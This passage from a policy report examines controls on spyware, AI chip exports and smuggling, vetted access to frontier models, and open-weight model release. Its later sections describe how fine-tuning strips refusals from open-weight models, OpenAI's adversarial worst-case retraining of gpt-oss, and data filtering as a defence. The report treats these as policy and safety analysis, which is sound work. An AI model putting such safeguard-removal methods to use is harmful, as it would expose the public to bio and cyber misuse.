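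It is unclear whether the tool ICE certified was Graphite. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that the contract closed in January 2026 and that the Department of Homeland Security said in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon. In July, Peters was still asking for the reports the order requires. So an agency has followed the order, at least outwardly, but outsiders cannot tell whether a bad record would have led to a refusal. Publishing the reasons for each certification, with operational details removed, would make this much easier to judge.

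### NSO and its rivals in late 2026

NSO has been trying to re-enter the American market. A group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought it, and in November 2025 the company named David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel and friend of President Trump, as chairman. Friedman says the new leadership has strengthened the company's governance and that preventing abuse depends on finding trustworthy clients. NSO spent at least $7.6 million, according to Panagiotopoulos, on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024.

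The campaign had not removed NSO from the Entity List by mid-2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports no additions to or removals from the list in the first half of the year, and The Straits Times still described NSO as blacklisted in June. American ownership might eventually help NSO avoid the restriction, since the list applies to foreign organisations. NSO has published a new transparency report, but *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* found no concrete evidence in it that the company respects human rights or makes its customers do so.

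Events in Serbia are a more useful test of the new management. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the Citizen Lab had confirmed by examining a device. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) then found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protest movement, was hacked with Pegasus that year. Investigators have identified at least 14 other people in Serbia targeted with advanced spyware in 2026, many of them shortly before local elections in March.

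The customer may have bought Pegasus before Friedman arrived, so the case does not show that the new owners approved a bad sale. But the hacking happened after they took over, and their safeguards did not prevent it. They should also have known to watch Serbia, because researchers had reported spyware attacks on activists and journalists there in earlier years.

Trade restrictions have not put NSO's rivals out of business either. The United States added Candiru, another Israeli company, to the Entity List on the same day as NSO. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) reports that the Citizen Lab has traced Candiru infections at Al Jazeera to targeted online advertisements that could infect a device without a click. The United States also listed the spyware makers Intellexa and Cytrox in 2023, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities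 to Entity List*. But in December 2025 the Trump administration lifted separate financial sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

Stars and Stripes says that NSO's listing significantly hurt its finances, and NSO's lobbying budget suggests that it badly wants to be taken off the list. But *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities in the spyware market, spread over 42 countries, so a government that loses one supplier can probably find another. The number of contracts NSO cancels is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse it prevents.

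### Who misuses the product, and who can stop them

The three products gave regulators very different problems.

| | Likely misusers | Can anyone see the misuse? | Can the seller stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | A small share of a very large public | Rarely, since the product hides what users say | Hardly ever, once the user has the software |
| Intrusion tools | Criminals and spies who use the same methods as defenders | Sometimes, after an attack | Only if the tool depends on the seller's service or updates |
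| Spyware | Government agencies that the seller and its government approved | Occasionally, when an expert examines a phone | Usually, by ending support or access |

Licensing was a poor fit for encryption because officials could not have vetted hundreds of millions of users, and refusing a license would not have stopped determined criminals from getting a copy. Distinguishing between buyers was more practical for intrusion tools, but only after the rules exempted the defensive work that the first draft would have covered.

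Spyware should be the easiest of the three to control. It has few buyers, each contract is worth a lot of money, and the program needs constant updates as phone makers repair the flaws it uses. NSO can therefore withdraw its Pegasus spyware after a sale, which a landmine manufacturer cannot do with its mines. Yet the record is bad, and most of the known abuse of Pegasus seems to have come from approved buyers rather than from diversion to others.

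Better vetting would help, but the Mexican example shows its limits, because the same state used Pegasus against both a drug lord and journalists. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab says such tools create an "unbearable temptation for abuse". A buyer that passes a check today may also have a different government in five years. A responsible seller would need to see how its customers choose their targets, or let an independent auditor review their choices. Police and intelligence agencies will resist this because it would expose their investigations to a foreign company. The seller would also lose customers, so it is unlikely to insist on such access unless its government makes it a condition of the licence.

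## Can AI chips and powerful models be kept to approved users?

Advanced AI chips ought to be easier to control than spyware, because each chip has a serial number and a large AI project needs thousands of chips. A powerful AI model is software, but its developer can keep it on its own computers and let approved customers use it over the internet.

### The American rules on AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, tightened the original 2022 controls in October 2023. The research group Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, developed a chip called the H20 that complied with the rules, and that in April 2025 the bureau required a licence for it too.

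In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 it went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese companies in return for 25% of the revenue. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the H200 is six times as powerful as the other American chips China was allowed to buy.

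Two rules now matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, covers direct sales to China. Officials consider applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, but normally refuse anything more powerful. The seller has to certify several things:

- American customers will face no delays, and China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do.
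- An independent American laboratory will test samples to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller says.
- The sale does not break the rules on military uses and users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

The seller must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. The laboratory test is the easiest condition to verify, but it only measures what the chip can do. Compliance with the conditions on military use and remote users depends on what the buyer does after delivery.

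The second rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and deals with chips outside China. A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one over the internet in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across them.

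The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. The bureau cited the risk that chips would be diverted. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it is too early to tell how well the rule works.

### Why sell to China at all?

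Supporters of licensed sales want other countries to build on American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Miller & Chevalier quote, called for exporting the "full AI technology stack" to countries willing to join an American alliance. The January rule applies some of this reasoning to China, a rival, provided American customers come first.

Licensing some sales also lets a government find out who has the chips and require inspections. If it refuses every sale, buyers may turn to smugglers, and it won't know where the chips are. FDD reports that Chinese buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of buying H200s, but that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, did not say whether any had taken place.

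These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on a buyer's declared purpose being a reliable guide to how the chips will be used. A chip can process medical scans one day and run a war game the next without moving, so an inspector who finds it in the right building has confirmed only its location. Electronic location tracking would make smuggling harder, but it wouldn't show how the chip was being used either.

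Another brief by FDD (2026) describes procurement documents in which the Chinese military planned to use Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. A growing share of the military's processors came from the Chinese company Huawei, but FDD infers that it kept buying Nvidia chips because China lacked good substitutes for high-end computing. If so, keeping the chips from the military would make a real difference, whereas the old limits on encryption did little because foreign companies could easily supply replacements.

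### What the smuggling cases show

American prosecutors have brought four large chip-smuggling cases since November 2025. The figures below come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), which compiled them from Justice Department documents.

| Case | What prosecutors describe | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand by a company posing as an estate agent | $3.89 million in payments |
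| Hao Global, Texas | Chips shipped under labels such as "adapter modules" | $160 million in chips |
| Super Micro | Servers that a company in Southeast Asia passed on to China | $510 million in servers |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers sent to China through Kuala Lumpur | $300 million in servers |

The total is about $974 million, though the amounts do not all measure the same thing. In the Super Micro case, the company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers, so the total could be much higher if more of them reached China.

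U.S. prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case on December 8, 2026. They accused a third man, Shuwei Shao, of conspiring with two men they had charged in March, and alleged that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The prosecutor in charge said these included customers "with ties to the Chinese military" (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these accusations.

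Nvidia is not accused of taking part. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard for the company to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". The cases fit this explanation, though it is a convenient one for a company that profits from every sale. Diversion by later buyers is also a problem for licensing, since officials mostly examine the first buyer.

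However, some of these cases were not failures of licensing. Until November 2026, a seller apparently did not need a licence to send advanced chips to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Thailand, so smugglers who used those countries avoided the licensing system without having to deceive officials. The new rule formally closes that gap, and it will help if officials are better at recognising front companies than the sellers were.

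There is some reason to doubt that AI chips are kept to approved users. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the two companies have empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to military suppliers under sanctions. Two buyers are too few to judge the whole system. An empty office doesn't prove that a company will misuse chips, but an official could have discovered it with a single visit.

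Outsiders also disagree about how independently the government enforces the rules. The New York Times reported that a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed suddenly stopped after months of work. Slashdot's headline, *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), connects the halt to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more innocent explanation, that the department paused so prosecutors could proceed. The December indictment makes the second explanation more believable, though both could be true.

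### Estimating what the courts do not see

Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, combines public evidence with a probabilistic model to estimate the total. The model uses a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity to calculate a range of totals. The paper estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

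The top of this range is more than twenty times the bottom, so the median is a rough guide at best. The authors also argue that a lot of smuggling is likely, because China has a long history of obtaining restricted American technology with few penalties, and American chips perform better than the ones its companies can buy legally. Those are good reasons, but they don't help much in choosing between estimates of 20,000 and 200,000 chips.

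The prosecutions are a partial check on this range. If the $974 million had all been spent on chips at $30,000 each, the four cases would account for about 32,000 chips. The real number would be lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and not all of the shipments were in 2024. Still, four cases on this scale make the bottom of the range look less likely than the middle.

Even 10,000 chips could matter, because if they were as powerful as the January rule allows, they would provide more than 17 times the computing power that the November rule treats as significant. Calculating a diversion rate from either figure would also require the number of chips sold legally to the countries the smugglers used.

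CNAS (2023), an earlier report from the same think tank, forecast that smugglers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, assuming enforcement budgets stayed roughly the same. The 2025 median is well above that forecast, perhaps partly because the tighter rules of October 2023 made smuggling more profitable. A control can therefore increase the number of smuggled chips while reducing the total that reaches China. Judging whether the controls work requires comparing the smuggling estimate with the number of chips China would have bought without them, though opponents sometimes treat a large estimate alone as proof that the controls don't work.

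The penalties may be too small to discourage a profitable trade. Peters (2026), the official in charge of enforcement, told Congress that misuse of American technology was growing faster than his resources. The maximum fine per violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. On fines alone, a reseller who makes a 50% profit on each deal would come out ahead unless at least a quarter of the deals led to the maximum penalty. Individuals also risk up to 20 years in prison, which is probably a better deterrent for those American police can arrest.

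### The end-use checks

The bureau sends officials to visit foreign buyers before it approves a sale or after delivery. The officials rate each visit "favourable" if the buyer is following the rules, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if they could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused or nobody could find the company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a sale. The bureau handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for each of those 54 visits. The report does not give the share of checks that were unfavourable.

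The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives some results for earlier years, covering checks on all kinds of goods that might have been headed for Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) |
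| Both years | 676 | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |

The bureau's specialists chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the 6% misuse rate is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary American exports. For example, if 1% of all shipments were high-risk, and 6% of those broke the rules compared with 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 0.16%.

The 6% figure is also unreliable for risky shipments, because the specialists had no common method for choosing them. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back as far as five years, and most did not know about or use the bureau's guide. The unfavourable share rose from 1% to 7% in a year, which could reflect more violations, better selection of shipments, or both.

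Other problems make the share too low. If all the unverified buyers were breaking the rules, the share would be almost 20%. Officials usually notify the foreign government or the company before they visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. A check also begins with a recorded export, so goods smuggled out under a false description may never be considered for one. For comparison, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that just under a third of the cases the State Department closed in its separate programme for arms exports in 2025 were unfavourable. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their cases differently, so the gap is weak evidence of which buyers are more honest.

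Very few exports to China are checked. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, about one for every 14,600. Officials never carried out 23 of those checks, and managers learned of this only from the auditors. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million, so the direct damage may have been small. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list. This is more worrying, because the list is how a bad result is supposed to affect the next sale.

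Most exports are harmless, so the bureau doesn't need to check them all. It could check a much larger share of AI chips, since there are fewer buyers and each shipment is valuable. The bureau agreed to improve its supervision, and Congress has given it more money. For now, there is good evidence that officials can confirm what a chip is and where it was on a particular day, but it is mostly an assumption that the chip will stay there and that the buyer will use it for the declared purpose.

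### China's draft controls

China is also considering controls on what its companies may send abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, published on October 16, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

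The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. This is practical because nobody can recall public technology, but it applies the lightest rules to the versions whose users are hardest to identify. If the main aim were to prevent misuse, one would expect these versions to face the strictest rules. The exemption makes more sense if China mainly wants to protect valuable secrets while its open models continue to gain users abroad.

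China's draft also treats remote access differently than the American chip rule does. It would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers overseas, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or app. American officials concluded that remote access to chips could defeat their controls. For a model, remote access can make control easier, because the supplier keeps the only copy and can see what customers ask for.

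### Vetted access to models

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced AI models, but the November rule removed that category from the American control list. The companies that make the most powerful models are therefore largely free to decide who may use them. Some have in effect created a private licence. Applicants explain who they are and what they want to do, and the company approves or refuses them and can watch for misuse afterwards.

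Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic says in its announcement that Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted in those fields. This arrangement is meant to help with the problem, raised by Anderljung and Hazell, of telling criminals from security professionals.

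OpenAI began a comparable scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for their teams. A scheme open to individuals is fairer to independent researchers, who find many software flaws and may not have an employer to vouch for them. But an organisation is easier to investigate than an individual and has more to lose if one of its staff misuses the model.

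The best-supported condition is that the supplier can withdraw access. A model supplier can do this because approved customers never receive the model itself, while a chip exporter can't withdraw access after delivery. The model supplier can also monitor every request, whereas American officials checked only about one in 14,600 exports to China in person. The supplier loses these advantages if someone steals the model's weights.

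The company can be less certain who is using the model. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but a colleague may borrow the login or a criminal may steal it. This is the software equivalent of diversion. If someone is monitoring how accounts are used, it should be easier to notice than a missing server, because a hospital's account would look strange if it suddenly started probing banks' computer systems.

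The applicant's purpose is even harder to verify. A security tester's work is legitimate only if the owner of the system has agreed to it. The company could ask for a contract or a letter from the owner, but this would delay approval. Otherwise, it has to assume that people with the right job and a good reputation will use the model for the work they described. This is surely true of most applicants, but the approved buyers of the Pegasus spyware also had the right job, and many of them misused it.

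Vetting also hurts some honest applicants, even if the company does it well. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them intend harm. The company correctly refuses 90 of the 100, but also mistakenly refuses 10% of the honest applicants. It has then approved 8,920 people, of whom only 10 intend harm. But 990 of the 1,080 people it refused, or 92%, were honest. Legitimate researchers can therefore be expected to complain about even a well-run scheme, which is why it needs a quick appeal process.

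The value of the arrangement also depends on the safeguards on Fable, the public version, and better vetting cannot make up for faults in them. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the safeguards separate a member of the public from an approved laboratory. Refusing someone access to Mythos achieves little if the safeguards on Fable are weak, and many people with harmless questions will have to apply if they are too broad.

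Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own standards for approving customers, and both earn money from the customers they approve. NSO had the same conflict of interest, and it claimed not to know whom its customers were targeting. A company that runs a model on its own computers can hardly claim that, but outsiders cannot calculate a misuse rate unless the companies publish how many applicants they approved, how many accounts they later closed and why.

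A vetting scheme can work perfectly and still have a limited effect. If Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate is right, the people it refuses need to wait only a few months for publicly available models to catch up. Vetted access may be most useful for giving defenders a head start during Toner's adaptation buffer. That is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, since each week a security team waits for a decision shortens its head start.

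## Open-weight models: do safeguards survive release, and what would limits change?

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet their customers only because they keep their models on their own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose its users and usually doesn't know who they are. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on whether the model's built-in safeguards survive once strangers can alter it, and on whether people who want to misuse it could get something similar anyway.

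### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, close accounts, and replace the model with a safer version for every customer at once. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone else runs. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who benefit from the fault have a reason not to. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House committee on China to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models, notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The developer may therefore not know where the copies are.

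Some oversight remains because the best open models are very large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill about 1.5 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people will use such a model through a hosting company, which can choose to keep records and close accounts. But a criminal group with money can rent its own servers, and smaller open models run on a laptop.

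### The case for release

The main advantage for many users is control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The model runs on the phone, so unlike a hosted model, it works without a signal.

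Open models are also cheaper than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index and cost 60% as much. People who never download a model benefit too, because cheaper rivals limit what the closed companies can charge. If only a few companies controlled the most capable models, they would have a great deal of power over everyone who depends on those models.

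Researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Much of the research on safeguards depends on this. Missing information about training data limits this scrutiny, though. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

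Defenders can use open models. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. Kapoor and Narayanan made the same point about earlier tools for finding software flaws.

### The case for holding some models back

The best-known argument against release is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. They agreed that open release had done more good than harm for most software and most AI, but argued that some highly capable models of the near future might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not release these models openly, at least at first. Developers could instead share them in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access.

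This argument is strong largely because a developer can end a delay but cannot undo a release. However, waiting also withholds benefits, and the alternatives replace some of them better than others. Special access may be good enough for safety researchers, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep its records private or a farmer without internet access. The case for holding back is therefore persuasive only when the possible harm is very large, and Seger and colleagues limited it to such cases.

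### American policy since 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended to the Biden White House that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict the weights of systems then available (NTIA, 2024). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, summarised the finding as "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

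NTIA wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option to restrict certain classes of weights later. This is sensible but harder than it sounds, because released weights can't be recalled. If the government learns that a model is dangerous after thousands of people have downloaded it, the government can restrict only future models, so monitoring isn't much use unless it detects the danger before release.

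Since then the government has followed the half of this advice that opposed restrictions. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The White House has been less consistent in its support. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies in August 2026.

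Monitoring has been less successful. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On August 4 the administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the rules of the voluntary review. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models.

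The exemption looks backwards, because it removes testing where mistakes are permanent. One argument for the exemption is that the best closed models are ahead of the open ones, so testing them gives the government some warning of what open models will be able to do a few months later. But tests of a closed model don't show what happens when somebody retrains an open one.

Officials still examine foreign models. British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release.

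### How long do refusals last?

A customer of a hosted model can only use prompts to try to get past its refusals of dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can change the model itself. Further training can remove the refusals and leave the model's abilities largely intact. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

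O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that people can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. One of the strongest existing safeguards also quickly stopped working when they retrained a model on harmless text, so a company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions could accidentally weaken its safeguards. This would be careless use rather than misuse, but the weakened model might then go into a product that thousands of people use.

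The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into computer systems, so there was little protection to remove.

Refusals still prevent some misuse of an open model, because many people who make a dangerous request on impulse will not bother to retrain it. They do very little to stop determined misusers, so a test of the model as released mostly measures how it behaves for people who do not modify it.

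### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI staff acted as an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

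The refusal rate fell to almost zero. To judge the danger, the staff compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the others |
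| Outside biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an earlier open model |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below human experts |
| Hacking competitions for professionals | Below o3 |
| Attacks on small simulated networks | No successes without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High, and OpenAI released it.

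This test is much better than counting refusals, because the testers assume that the safeguard will fail and measure what happens then. Unlike OpenAI, the people who tested the M85's fuze did not have to worry about anyone trying to break it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find the model safe, but it published the scores and the weaknesses of its method, including a fairly small training set and simple tools. It did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

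However, gpt-oss was acceptable because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous without its safeguards, so the result does not show that the safeguards work. A stronger model could easily fail the same test, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They also warned developers not to look only at marginal risk, because small increases add up.

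A test before release also can't rule out that later techniques will make a model more dangerous. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the best techniques it had in 2025, but people will be able to retrain it with the techniques of 2030. Toner mentions that someone might find a method that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If training cannot reliably hide what a model knows, a developer can instead try not to teach the model that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training small models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

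They removed documents on dangerous biology in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. A small AI model could then read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded about 8% of all documents in the main part of training, most of which must have been harmless.

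To measure the effect of filtering without handling dangerous material, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to clean up the set, because always choosing the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On the harder version of the cleaned-up questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

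The filtered models also resisted retraining fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps, and the models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge.

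In absolute terms, the resistance is modest. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs very little, and an attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding good training data, since the dataset they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. That seems right for an amateur. An expert who could assemble such a dataset would have less trouble, but would also need the model's help less.

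A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a person gives it or that it finds on the web. Another kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Other researchers removed abusive text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise information to be rude, as it does to explain a laboratory method.

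They also tried adding false information about biology to confuse the model further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores.

OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. It cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data was not cut this way. The two results are compatible, because half of a large collection may be enough to learn from. They suggest that a filter has to remove nearly all the relevant material to do much good, which means discarding a lot of harmless science as well.

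### Hacking skill is harder to remove

Moonshot provided the most useful test on a powerful model when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody was trying to teach it this. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

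It then gave several models the same in-house test. Each model had to exploit a recently published flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, to run its own code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cut doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain from the additional training. The released model is still far better at this than Kimi K3, which in July failed to take control of the target in any of the 41 tasks that the British and American testers set it. The best closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

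There are two likely reasons why filtering did less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming skill. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good all-round model, but one that wants to sell a programming assistant has to train it on programming.

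Moonshot says it did not want open models to advance what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cut helped somewhat by this standard, because the uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test and the released version did not. But it probably made little difference to criminals, who can download DeepSeek's model instead. Someone could also try to train the missing skill back in, and Moonshot's scores don't measure how well that would work.

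### How far behind are open models?

If open models are nearly as good as closed ones, limiting any one model changes little. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on a general index and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag in hacking.

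| What is compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general score, on the day its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days |
| The same model on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, on December 3 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

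The lag grows by a day each day until the next good open release, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But O'Brien and colleagues put the usual lag at six to twelve months in 2025, so open models may have been catching up.

The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from Zhipu, the company that makes GLM-5.3. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The example gives a rough idea of how long a company can keep a dangerous skill out of general circulation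 by restricting its own model. It doesn't show that the gap has closed, because five months is close to six.

### How much time a limit buys

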